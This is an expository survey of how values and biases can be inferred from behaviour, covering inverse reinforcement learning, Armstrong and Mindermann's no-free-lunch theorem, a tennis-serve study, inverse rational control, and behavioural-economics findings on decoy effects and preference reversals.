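The walker loses 8 by always choosing the café instead of the restaurant. If the observer sets ε at 8, he concludes that the restaurant is worth at most 10, which is true. If a second person with the same tastes always goes to the restaurant and loses nothing, the restaurant must be worth at least 2. Together, the two people's choices put its value between 2 and 10. This range is much less precise than the softmax estimate, but it contains the true value.

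The conclusion depends heavily on the limit ε. The observer would conclude that the restaurant is worth at most 3 if the walker's limit is 1, and at most 52 if it is 50. Kim and colleagues prove that their method can identify the rewards that make the best policy optimal even if nobody in the data plays well. But the proof requires that the people vary enough and that the limits are nearly exact for some of them. The observer could not know that the walker loses exactly 8 without already knowing what the restaurant is worth. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown limits by checking performance on separate data, but this requires some other way to recognise good performance.

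Even correct limits leave many rewards in the set, including one that assigns everything the same value and so makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the observed people most outperform a baseline policy, such as random choice. This reintroduces an assumption about the people, that they do better than the baseline.

In a simulated 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each person knew only one shortcut. With data from all 20 people, the correct route scored 0.043 below the best possible under the reward recovered by the new method, and 0.550 below under the reward recovered by a maximum-entropy method. The maximum-entropy method made the same kind of mistake as the walker's observer, since it treated a shortcut that most people did not know about as one they did not want. The comparison used only simulated people, and Kim and colleagues set the precision of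 the maximum-entropy model in advance rather than fitting it.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, also replace a single estimate with a range, in a study of AI systems. They assume that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise but not how it believes the world works. In one example, the observer wants to predict which of two treatments a system will choose for patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at a certain level. The system's past choices and their results show only that it expects the second treatment to be between 0.4 worse and 0.8 better than the first, where the difference could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The observer therefore cannot rule out either choice, even knowing the goal and assuming that the system pursues it without error.

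## Can a person's biases and values be learned together?

The observers in the previous section knew something about how people err, even if only an upper limit on the resulting losses. An observer who knows neither a person's errors nor their values has to infer both from the same behaviour.

Take Pavel, a chess player who captures every undefended pawn and usually loses the game because of it. At least four explanations fit.

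| What Pavel wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Pawns | Plans perfectly and collects as many as he can |
| To win | Looks one move ahead and judges the position by counting pieces |
| To lose | Looks one move ahead, counts pieces in the same way, and picks the move that seems least likely to lose |
| Nothing in particular | Takes free pawns regardless of the consequences |

Each row combines a reward R with a *planner* p, the procedure, good or bad, that turns a person's reward into a policy π, so p(R) = π. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether someone who knows π can work back to p and R. The answer matters to anyone who wants to help Pavel. A coach could leave him alone if he wants to collect pawns, would teach him to look further ahead if he is short-sighted, and could tell him that he may resign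 if he wants to lose.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every possible situation, so he has nothing left to learn by watching. Even then, for any policy and any reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy. The proof takes one line, because it only needs a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Pavel's behaviour is therefore compatible with every reward, including one for losing.

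Bayes' rule does not help without a further assumption. The probability of the behaviour given a reward is

P(π given R) = sum over planners p of P(p) × P(π given R and p),

and the observer has to get P(p), the probability of each planner before seeing any behaviour, from somewhere else. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

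They call the result a *no-free-lunch theorem*, after a family of theorems in which no method does well without assumptions about the problem. It also limits what a helper can guarantee. The *regret* of a policy is how much less it earns than the best policy would. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose the helper must choose A or B for someone, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. Choosing A risks a regret of 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin reduces the worst case to an average of 1, and no other strategy does better. The theorem concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't show that a sensible guess about Pavel will usually be wrong, but it does show that the guess relies on assumptions that don't come from the data.

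### Why more situations do not help

In the video game with two doors, swapping the corridors showed whether the player liked the prizes or the doors. The observer could draw that conclusion because he knew that she followed the softmax rule with a positive β. Suppose he also considers players with a negative β, who usually pick the worse action. Reversing the sign of β and of every reward changes nothing, because

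exp((−β) × (−Q)) = exp(βQ).

A player with β = 5 who values the prizes at 0.5 and 0.7 takes the right door 73 per cent of the time before the swap and 27 per cent after it. A player with β = −5 who values them at −0.5 and −0.7 does the same. This second player dislikes both prizes and usually gets the one she dislikes more. Adding more versions of the game would not distinguish the two players.

The same trick works for any planner. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R gives p(R), the behaviour the observer started with.

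An observer can still use new situations to decide between particular explanations. If Pavel leaves one pawn alone to win two pawns three moves later, he is looking more than one move ahead. If he misses such chances, he is not a perfect collector of pawns, but the observer can still call him an imperfect one, and can make the same kind of revision after every new surprise. Two environments can be enough to recover the reward when the planner is known, because each one adds a constraint on the reward. When the planner is unknown, each environment constrains only the combination of planner and reward.

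### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

Scientists constantly face several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, gives the example of a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. Both theories predict the same orbits, so astronomers don't need to choose between them to make predictions. But two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour and still call for very different kinds of help. A reader commenting on the post describes someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. On one account, the coffee is a mistake that the person would rather stop making. On another, the mistake is not trying heroin, because anyone who tried it would want more.

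To test whether simplicity would select the right account, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can produce the policy by running one on the other, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three uninformative pairs come close to this minimum:

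- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with the same rewards made negative.

Each version needs only the program for the policy and a few extra lines. In the version with a reward of 1, Pavel is perfectly rational and every game he lost went exactly as he wanted. An observer looking for the simplest account could easily settle on that version.

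The reversed pair, −p and −R, is also about as simple as the true one, because a program that searches for the smallest total is no longer than one that searches for the largest. So simplicity gives the observer no good reason to think Pavel wants to win rather than lose.

These results require a reasonable programming language, one in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum take little code. Somebody could make Pavel's true planner and reward the simplest pair by designing a language in which a single symbol stands for them, but they would need to know the true pair already.

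Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the uninformative ones. The true pair has to specify how strong every bias is in every situation, and they believe much of this information is missing from the policy. In one of their examples, an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include how much of each price was error. People also disagree about what counts as an error. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour differently, and in another some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

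If the claim is right, preferring simpler explanations leads an observer away from the truth. Suppose the true pair of biases and values takes 100 more bits to describe than an uninformative pair. An observer who halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit would consider the true pair about 10³⁰ times less likely than the uninformative one.

The evidence for this claim is indirect. Disagreement between cultures shows that people's judgments of rationality contain something that behaviour does not, but the facts about Pavel's planner might be simpler than people's opinions of it. In the published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one referee wanted evidence from people performing actual tasks. Another thought the submitted version had not justified its assumption about complexity, and pointed out that "among the simplest"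 means little if the allowance for extra code is large, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. That referee found Armstrong and Mindermann's reply on this point convincing, but still considered the no-free-lunch theorem close to one that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017.

The argument is only slightly weaker if the claim is false. Even if the shortest program for Pavel's behaviour does run his true planner on his true reward, the uninformative pairs could contain that same program and be only slightly longer, and the reversed pair would be as simple as before. Simplicity might then favour the truth by a small margin, but the choice of programming language could also produce a margin that small.

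Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the planner that ignores the reward, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three uninformative pairs listed above, but a combination of two of them, with one used in half of all situations and the other in the rest, could still meet the requirement.

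Yet people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions*, which go beyond simplicity and which nobody could have learned from observation alone. Researchers who want to infer values and biases together have to choose some of these assumptions, and their choice determines what they can find.

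### Choosing from a short list of biases

One option is to allow only a few kinds of planner. In work from 2015 and 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used Bayes' rule to infer people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sightedness and *hyperbolic discounting*. A person who discounts hyperbolically divides the value of a reward by an amount that grows steadily with the delay, for example 1 plus the number of steps to the reward, which makes very close rewards disproportionately attractive.

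Suppose a walker values a doughnut at 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 10, and discounts each by dividing its value by one plus the number of steps to reach it. One doughnut shop is three steps from her home. The café is five steps from home, and the road to it passes a second doughnut shop after four steps. From home, the café is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, the nearer doughnut shop 1.5 and the further one 1.2, so she sets out for the café. After four steps she is outside the second doughnut shop, where a doughnut is worth 6 and the café, one step further on, is worth only 5, so she goes in for a doughnut.

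An observer who allows only for random errors and sees a woman eat doughnuts every evening will probably conclude that she prefers them. An observer who considers hyperbolic discounting can also explain why she ignored the nearer doughnut shop, and will correctly infer that she values the café more than the doughnuts.

The inference works because the list is short and the observer assumes that both shops sell equally good doughnuts. If the second shop's doughnuts might be better, she may simply prefer that shop, which would explain her walks just as well. He can check whether the doughnuts are equally good to her by asking her to taste both, or by watching what she does when the shops swap locations. It is harder to check that the list contains her real bias. If every planner on it predicts her later walks badly, the list is incomplete, but even if one predicts them well, her real planner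 may still be one that nobody thought of. And if he adds the reversed planners to make the list more complete, he can no longer tell whether she likes the café or hates it.

### Learning the planner from data

Researchers would not need a longer list if they could learn the planner directly. One way is to watch people in tasks where the reward is known, train a model to reproduce how they turn that reward into actions, and then use the model where the reward is unknown. For example, a researcher could offer Pavel a large cash prize for winning a tournament. If Pavel still takes every free pawn and loses, he is probably short-sighted, and the researcher can allow for this when watching him play for fun.

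This requires that Pavel wants the prize much more than he wants pawns, and that he plans the same way with and without money at stake. The researcher can test part of the second assumption by training on some prize games and predicting his play in prize games of a different kind. This test can't include the games played for fun, because the researcher doesn't know Pavel's reward in them. The studies of chess clocks also showed that people change how long they think as circumstances change, so they may plan differently from one task to another.

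The other way, which needs no known rewards, starts with a model of a noisy-optimal planner and trains the planner and the reward together until they fit the person's behaviour. If real planners are close to optimal, training should stop near the true pair before it reaches any of the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann considered an early version of this work a promising first attempt. But a researcher cannot confirm from behaviour that a person is close to optimal. If Pavel's moves are nearly optimal for someone who wants to win, they are also nearly the worst possible for someone who wants to lose.

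Rohin Shah and colleagues tested both approaches in 2019 on simulated people with known biases. Learning the planner could recover the reward better than assuming the wrong bias. But the learned planner was a neural network that only approximated planning, and the approximation lost much more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They concluded that, for now, researchers need a compromise between learning everything from data and building in what is known about human biases. Because the people were simulated, the tests don't show how well a planner learned from a real person on one task would transfer to another.

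A much weaker assumption, that people generally get more of what they want when they have more time to think, would be enough to exclude the reversed pairs. Under this assumption, if Pavel wins more often in slow games than in fast ones, he must want to win, because a player who wanted to lose would lose more often in slow games. An observer can measure how Pavel's results vary with time, but must still assume that more thinking helps him get what he wants. The assumption also leaves much undecided, such as how much Pavel enjoys taking pawns.

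Evidence from inside the decision maker might settle more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat. Her opponent, Bob, bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could read her code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are good or bad. Even then, the researcher would have to trust that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that. A human brain has no such labels, so a researcher would first have to work out which activity represents what.

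### When the goal is known

In Alice's case, her belief about Bob's cards is a third unknown. If an observer knew her goal, they could infer that belief from her call. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach with professional tennis players, who almost certainly want to win.

In tennis, one player serves throughout a *service game*, which a player wins by scoring at least four points and leading by at least two. If the first serve of a point misses, the server gets a second. The researchers classify each serve as going to the receiver's left, to the right, or straight at the body. Servers mix the three directions so that the receiver can't predict them. As in matching pennies, if the server uses all three in a Nash equilibrium, each must give the same chance of winning the service game.

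Mark Walker and John Wooders had found roughly this equality in 2001 in a small set of Grand Slam matches, and a 2023 study had confirmed it with nearly 500,000 serves. Anderson and colleagues used records of hard-court matches that volunteers had compiled for the Match Charting Project, and focused on six men who had each been ranked first in the world. They had data on 2,937 serves from 346 games in which Rafael Nadal served to Novak Djokovic. Nadal sent 40 per cent of his first serves to Djokovic's left, 28 per cent at the body and 32 per cent to the right. On second serves he aimed at the body 54 per cent of the time and to the right only 5 per cent.

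To compare directions, they calculated the action value of each in every situation. A situation s consists of the score, whether the serve is a first or a second, and the directions of the last two first serves, which can affect both the server's accuracy and the receiver's readiness. The reward is 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it, so values are simply chances of winning. For a first serve in direction d,

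Q(s, d) = P(in) × [P(point) × V(point won) + (1 − P(point)) × V(point lost)] + (1 − P(in)) × V(second serve).

P(in) is the chance that the serve lands in, and P(point) is the chance that the server then wins the rally. Both depend on s and d. There are 298 situations, too many to estimate separately from a few hundred games, so the researchers described each pair of players with 44 numbers, 12 for how the server chooses directions and 32 for what happens next.

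They then tested whether all three directions had equal values in every situation. For most of these elite players, including Nadal, Djokovic and Roger Federer, the test strongly rejected equality. This test was more likely than earlier ones to detect a difference, partly because it used whole service games, where the scoring system magnifies small advantages. A player who wins 55 per cent of points instead of 50 per cent wins 62 per cent of his service games instead of half.

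The estimated gains from aiming serves better are large. If Nadal always served in the direction with the highest value against Djokovic, his chance of winning a service game would rise from 71 to 91.5 per cent. If he were equally likely to win every service point, this would mean winning about 71 points in 100 instead of 59. The gains were significant for all 94 combinations of server, receiver and surface with enough data, and were generally larger for players who were weaker relative to their opponents.

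The headline figure overstates what a server could gain in practice, because a receiver would adapt to a server who predictably picked the best direction. Anderson and colleagues therefore do not recommend that strategy. They also calculated mixed strategies that are harder to detect, and these still won significantly more games than the players' own strategies.

Picking the best of several noisy estimates also exaggerates the gain. Suppose all three directions win 60 per cent of points and a researcher has data on 100 serves in each. The direction that looks best will show a win rate of about 64 per cent on average, although switching to it would gain nothing. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the calculation with many plausible values for the true chances instead of their single best estimates, and the improved strategies still did better than the players' actual ones. This supports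 the conclusion that the players could gain, but any error in the 44-number description of the game would affect this check too.

### Wrong beliefs or poor planning?

Players who want to win but serve suboptimally might plan badly, or they might misjudge how well each serve works. Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers follow the softmax rule with values based on their own beliefs about P(in) and P(point), then looked for the beliefs that best explained the serves. They did this for three planners. The first maximises the chance of winning the service game, the second the chance of winning the current point, and the third the chance of winning on the current serve, as if there were no second serve.

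The researchers could usually reject the planner that ignores the second serve, because players serve quite differently on first and second serves. They could nearly always reject the planner that considers the whole service game, because it could explain the serves only if players were much too pessimistic about their own chances. The planner that considers one point at a time usually fitted best. Given the beliefs inferred for it, players chose almost as well as they could. The researchers conclude that the losses come mainly from wrong beliefs about the server's and receiver's strengths and weaknesses, and hardly at all from an inability to plan.

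An observer can identify the server's beliefs here mainly because the reward is known. Without a known reward, a server who avoids his best serve might simply dislike it. Rawat and Rust, who cite the study as an example of identifying beliefs, also mention the need for reasonable restrictions on what those beliefs can be.

It is unusually safe to assume that a professional wants to win, but the model makes the narrower assumption that the server cares only about winning the current service game. Nadal might save an effective serve for a more important moment, or avoid a pattern that Djokovic could exploit later in the match. Some players may also prefer winning a long rally to winning with a single serve. The model would treat any of these as a false belief. Researchers could check whether players save their effective serves by comparing serves at important and unimportant stages of a match.

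The division between beliefs and planning is less certain than the finding that players could do better. When the researchers changed the planner, the inferred beliefs changed too, although the serves were the same. The model would treat a player who knows that serving to the left works better, but serves to the right from habit, as someone who thinks the right is better. Asking players to estimate their own success rates would help to distinguish habit from mistaken belief.

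### Inferring a person's picture of the task

*Inverse rational control* extends this approach to people and animals whose rewards are also uncertain. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) assume that a decision maker acts optimally according to an internal model of the task, which may be wrong.

1. Describe a family of possible internal models with a few parameters, such as how far each movement carries the player, how reliable the senses are and how much each outcome is worth.
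2. Train a neural network to play near-optimally for every model in the family, so that it produces a different policy for each set of parameters.
3. Find the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable, and with them reconstruct what the player believed at each moment.

The test task comes from neuroscience experiments in virtual reality. A "firefly" flashes on the ground and disappears, and the player has to steer to where it was, earning a reward if she stops close enough. She senses her own movement only imprecisely, so she becomes less certain of her position as she travels.

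As a simplified example of what the method can find, suppose a player believes that each push of the joystick moves her 1.25 metres when it actually moves her 1 metre. If the firefly is 10 metres away, she pushes eight times and stops 2 metres short. An observer who assumed she understood the controls would have to conclude that she wanted to stop there. Lunar Lander players who misjudged gravity created the same problem.

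But she might want to stop there. If stopping anywhere within 2 metres earned the reward and pushing took effort, a player who understood the controls perfectly would also stop after eight pushes. A target 20 metres away would separate the two explanations, because a player who misjudged the controls would stop 4 metres short and one who was saving effort would stop 2 metres short. More environments help here because the observer has reduced the possibilities to two. If the value of saving effort could change with distance in any way, saving effort could also explain stopping 4 metres short.

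Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that inferring the reward and the internal model together has no unique solution in general, so researchers can do it only if they restrict the family of models enough. In simulations of the firefly task, the method recovered the parameters about as accurately as the limited data allowed. Like other parameter-recovery checks, however, these simulations could not show whether the chosen family was wrong.

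The assumption of optimality is also difficult to test, because the best-fitting parameters always describe a player who is rational in some imagined version of the task. Daptardar and colleagues warn that a good fit does not prove that a real animal or person belongs to the model family, and they recommend enlarging the family where its assumptions seem false. But each enlargement makes it more likely that several combinations of reward and belief fit equally well. A researcher can test particular beliefs by experiment, for instance by changing how far each push carries the player and watching whether the player adjusts as the model predicts.

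### Why the mistakes are the hard part

All of these methods succeed by restricting the planner, the reward or the beliefs before looking at the behaviour. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that these restrictions cannot be treated as a technical detail. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of experiences. The observer must find any reasonable description of roughly what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every difficulty of collecting and processing data, but he considers it wide open.

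His reason is that accuracy, the usual guide in machine learning, stops being useful at this point. The table already predicts Pavel perfectly, which is enough to imitate him, mistakes included. To help Pavel do better, a coach has to know which parts of his behaviour to keep and which to discard, and a model of his mistakes provides this. A better fit cannot show whether the model has identified those parts correctly, because every pair of planner and reward that reproduces the table fits equally well.

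Christiano also doubts that a description of human mistakes would be any simpler than a complete description of human behaviour. In his view, people are the product of many interacting processes shaped by evolution, not rational agents with some noise added. If researchers asked what the brain as a whole is optimising, the most principled answer might be reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their values.

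He accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks that people do fairly well, such as driving from one place to another. The tennis study is a similar case, with a clear goal, three possible actions and a visible score. He expects such models to fail for decisions like how to design a city or run a company, where nobody can write down the reward or say what perfect play would be.

A coach may not need a complete model of Pavel's mistakes, though. Showing him that the free pawn leads to checkmate and asking whether he still wants to take it might be enough to tell a short-sighted player from a collector. This replaces a theory of his mistakes with the assumption that his answer, once he has seen the consequences, is a better guide to his wishes than his original move. That is plausible for a chess trap, but on larger questions people's answers can depend on how the choice is presented.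 Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science might show that the question of what a person really wants was never well defined.

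## Is there a single value function behind a person's choices?

The methods described so far assume that a person has one reward, from which a single value function follows. This is fairly safe in chess and tennis because the rules define winning. A chess player who prefers bishops to knights does so because she believes bishops improve her chances of winning, and an engine can check whether she is right. Because her ultimate goal is already known, her moves mainly reveal how she evaluates positions.

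Players' tastes can still make their choices hard to interpret. Suppose a player has a 50 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of drawing and a 40 per cent chance of losing, and her opponent offers a draw. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, playing on is worth 0.1 on average. If she accepts the draw, she may have misjudged the position, or she may dislike risk or need only a draw to win the tournament. Other players like quick wins or elegant attacks. An observer may be unable to tell a taste from a misjudgment, but can measure how much either reduces a player's expected score.

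A few choices outside games also have a clear standard. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of households choosing between complicated tariffs for the same energy. We can reasonably assume that households want to pay less, so an observer can call choosing the more expensive tariff a mistake.

Most choices have no such standard. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug and said whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Both groups could leave with the same things, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second. Infante and colleagues agree that this difference seems irrational, but point out that it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12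 too low.

### Adding an option that almost nobody wants

A third option can change how people choose between two others. In the *decoy effect*, the new option is clearly worse than one of the existing options, called the target, but not clearly worse than the other. People then choose the target more often. *Deviations of rational choice* reports figures from an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky in which one group chose between $6 and a nice pen, and another group could also choose a plain pen.

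| | Two options | Three options, softmax forecast | Three options, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 64% | 63% | 52% |
| Nice pen | 36% | 35% | 46% |
| Plain pen | not offered | 2% | 2% |

Under the softmax rule with fixed values and a fixed β, the ratio of money to nice pens stays at 64 to 36, so adding the plain pen should lower both shares slightly. Correlated hidden pay-offs, which economists use to fix the red-bus, blue-bus problem, would make the forecast worse, because the plain pen would then take most of its share from the similar nice pen. No fixed distribution of hidden pay-offs can explain the result. In such a model, a person who prefers $6 to the nice pen still prefers it when a plain pen is offered, so a new option can only take choices away from the existing ones. Mixing people with different values can't explain the result either, since the nice pen's share could not rise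 for any of them.

A modeller could let β fall when the third option appears, arguing that choosing becomes harder. This would bring the shares of the money and the nice pen closer together, as observed, but it could not change the shares of two options that people already choose equally often. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* reports decoy effects for such pairs in real wine purchases, although the researchers had to reconstruct which bottles each shopper could have considered.

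The pen experiment is weak evidence by itself. With 100 people in each group, chance would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more about one time in seven. Many later experiments found the effect, and *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* lists examples from gambles, visual judgments, consumer products, animals and slime mould. It also cites two studies that question how robust the effect is when people choose consumer products.

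The average effect can also be small and hide large differences between people. In an experiment in *Attraction to similar options*, 38 people chose the target 52 per cent of the time, when the expected rate was 50 per cent if the decoy had no influence. Individual rates ranged from 38 to 68 per cent. Only seven people differed reliably from 50 per cent, and two of them chose the target less than half the time. For many people and many choices, then, fixed values may be a good enough approximation.

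### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Fixed values face a more serious problem in *preference reversal*, where people rank the same two options differently depending on how they are asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets with nearly equal average pay-offs. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, with no real money at stake.

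| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether people have one true ranking and report it with random errors. Their model has three unknowns: the probability p that a person truly prefers the safe bet, an error rate for choosing and an error rate for pricing. To match the table, p(1 − p) would have to be about 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. It reaches that maximum at p = 0.5, where the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, but one was about 14 times as common as the other.

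This model gives everyone the same error rates, and less restrictive noise models can do better. In *Preference reversals and probabilistic choice*, Blavatskyy shows that random variation in choices and valuations can produce systematic reversals. Suppose someone who truly prefers a safe bet chooses it 90 per cent of the time but prices it higher than a long shot only 60 per cent of the time, because pricing is harder. She will choose the safe bet and price the long shot higher in 36 per cent of cases, but choose the long shot and price the safe bet higher in only 6 per cent.

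If the softmax rule governs both which bet a person chooses and which they price higher, then with fixed values and a positive β they can't usually choose one bet and also usually price the other higher. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants chose the safe bet three times and priced the long shot higher all three times, at 500, 650 and 550 points against 400 for the safe bet. Whichever bet he preferred, either his choices or his prices were wrong all three times. The group results in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk are Accompanied by Changes* are similar. On average, people chose the safe bet both times in 66 per cent of pairs but priced the long shot higher in 61 per cent.

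Someone with this pattern can lose money repeatedly. At his last stated prices, the participant would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and sell the safe bet for 400. He would again own neither bet but have 150 fewer points, and the cycle could start over.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downward, usually not far enough, but have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The size of the possible losses affected which bet people chose but not how they priced the bets. More people priced the long shot above the safe bet when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, but the relative size of the prizes had no effect on their choices.

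David Grether and Charles Plott expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to remove or greatly reduce preference reversals, but the reversals persisted in their 1979 experiments. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found them among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). The size of the effect varies a good deal. In *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024) tested 325 people and allowed them to say that they were indifferent. The usual reversal occurred in 17 per cent of pairs and the opposite one in 7 per cent, and two-thirds of the participants never made the usual one.

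Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, traced the inconsistency mainly to stated prices. In their first experiment, 101 people chose repeatedly between a safe bet (a 70 per cent chance of £15), a long shot (a 30 per cent chance of £40) and sure amounts from £4 to £12. A bet's value to a person was inferred from the sure amount they chose over it half the time. The median value was a little over £9 for the safe bet and £7 for the long shot, which agrees with the direct choices between the bets, 83 per cent of which favoured the safe bet. Only 10 people had inferred values that contradicted their direct choices. But when people stated prices, the usual reversal was strong, even in the same individuals.

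One set of values therefore describes most people's choices between these bets fairly well, but not their prices. Noise in pricing might explain part of the difference, because someone unsure what a long shot is worth has more room to guess too high than too low. However, Loomes and Pogrebna found that people overpriced all the bets compared with the values inferred from their choices. The same argument can't easily explain why people overpriced a safe bet worth £9 with a top prize of £15, where a guess can be up to £9 too low but only £6 too high.

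### Is there a rational agent inside?

Many economists treat some of these inconsistent choices as mistakes. They try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to calculate and perfect self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*. Methods that allow for biases when inferring a reward do much the same thing.

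Infante and colleagues object that this approach treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Removing the shell's effects is supposed to reveal what the inner agent wants, but psychologists have no account of how this agent would form complete and consistent preferences. Dividing the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one doesn't provide that account, because the slow system may not have consistent preferences.

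"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" gives the example of Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. The paper then introduces SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but makes no reasoning errors and never lacks information or self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he can follow his inclination toward the more prominent item without breaking any rule of logic, and his choice will depend on the display just as Joe's does. He could make up a fixed ranking to be consistent, but there would be little reason to call it Joe's true preference.

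This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch result, because Infante and colleagues doubt that a true reward always exists. They also explain why a model of optimal choice can still fit well. Most people like larger prizes and better odds, so a theory that assumes both will roughly match their choices, however they make them.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that purified preferences don't require an inner agent, because rationality can mean that a person's preferences are consistent, whatever process produced them. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but Joe could become consistent by always preferring cake or always preferring fruit, so consistency alone doesn't determine what he wants.

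Infante and colleagues accept a more modest use of these methods. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. She can fit a consistent model to those answers to reach a decision, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered preferences the patient already had.

### Keeping only the comparisons that hold everywhere

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, use a person's choices to define what is better for them, without trying to find their true preferences. Roughly, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, however the options are presented. Bernheim, in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, argues that this approach respects people's choices without relying on assumptions about their underlying goals that may be impossible to test.

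Suppose one person valued the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. In both cases she takes the mug over $3 and takes $8 over the mug, so the framework ranks the mug above $3 and below $8. It gives no ranking between the mug and $5, because she takes the $5 when choosing but keeps the mug when selling. It also gives no ranking between the safe bet and the long shot if choices and prices both count as evidence.

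The resulting ranking is incomplete but can't run in a circle. If A were better than B, B better than C and C better than A, a person offered all three could never choose one, since a better option would always be available, but people do choose. The lack of a circle protects the person from the kind of loss that the participant with the two bets could suffer.

A single slip would be enough to remove the comparison between two options. A softmax player with β = 5 picks the worse of two options that differ in value by 0.8 about 2 per cent of the time, which gives an 84 per cent chance of at least one slip in 100 choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard choices made when a person could not attend to or process information properly, but deciding which choices to discard again requires a theory of mistakes.

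The framework also can't correct a mistake that a person always makes. Pavel, the chess player who takes every free pawn and loses, never chooses the winning move when a pawn is available. Without a reason to discard his choices, an observer would have to rank taking the pawn above winning.

### Stable values that people can only estimate

Resource-rational theorists, who assume that people make good use of limited thinking, defend the single value function. They argue that a person has stable values but can only estimate them, so the other available options can provide useful information about those values.

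Suppose a shopper can't tell how good products A, B and C are and considers every ranking equally likely. She then notices that A is better than C. Of the six possible rankings, three put A above C, and two of those three also put A above B. The chance that A is better than B has risen from a half to two-thirds, so A is now her best choice, although neither A nor B has changed in value. If C had not been on the shelf, she would have had no reason to favour A over B.

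If this is right, decoys should matter less when people can judge the main options accurately. An observer who knew how the shopper estimates values could allow for the decoy and recover what A and B are worth to her. But the shopper's reasoning assumes that C is an ordinary product, so it would mislead her if the shop had stocked C only to make A look good.

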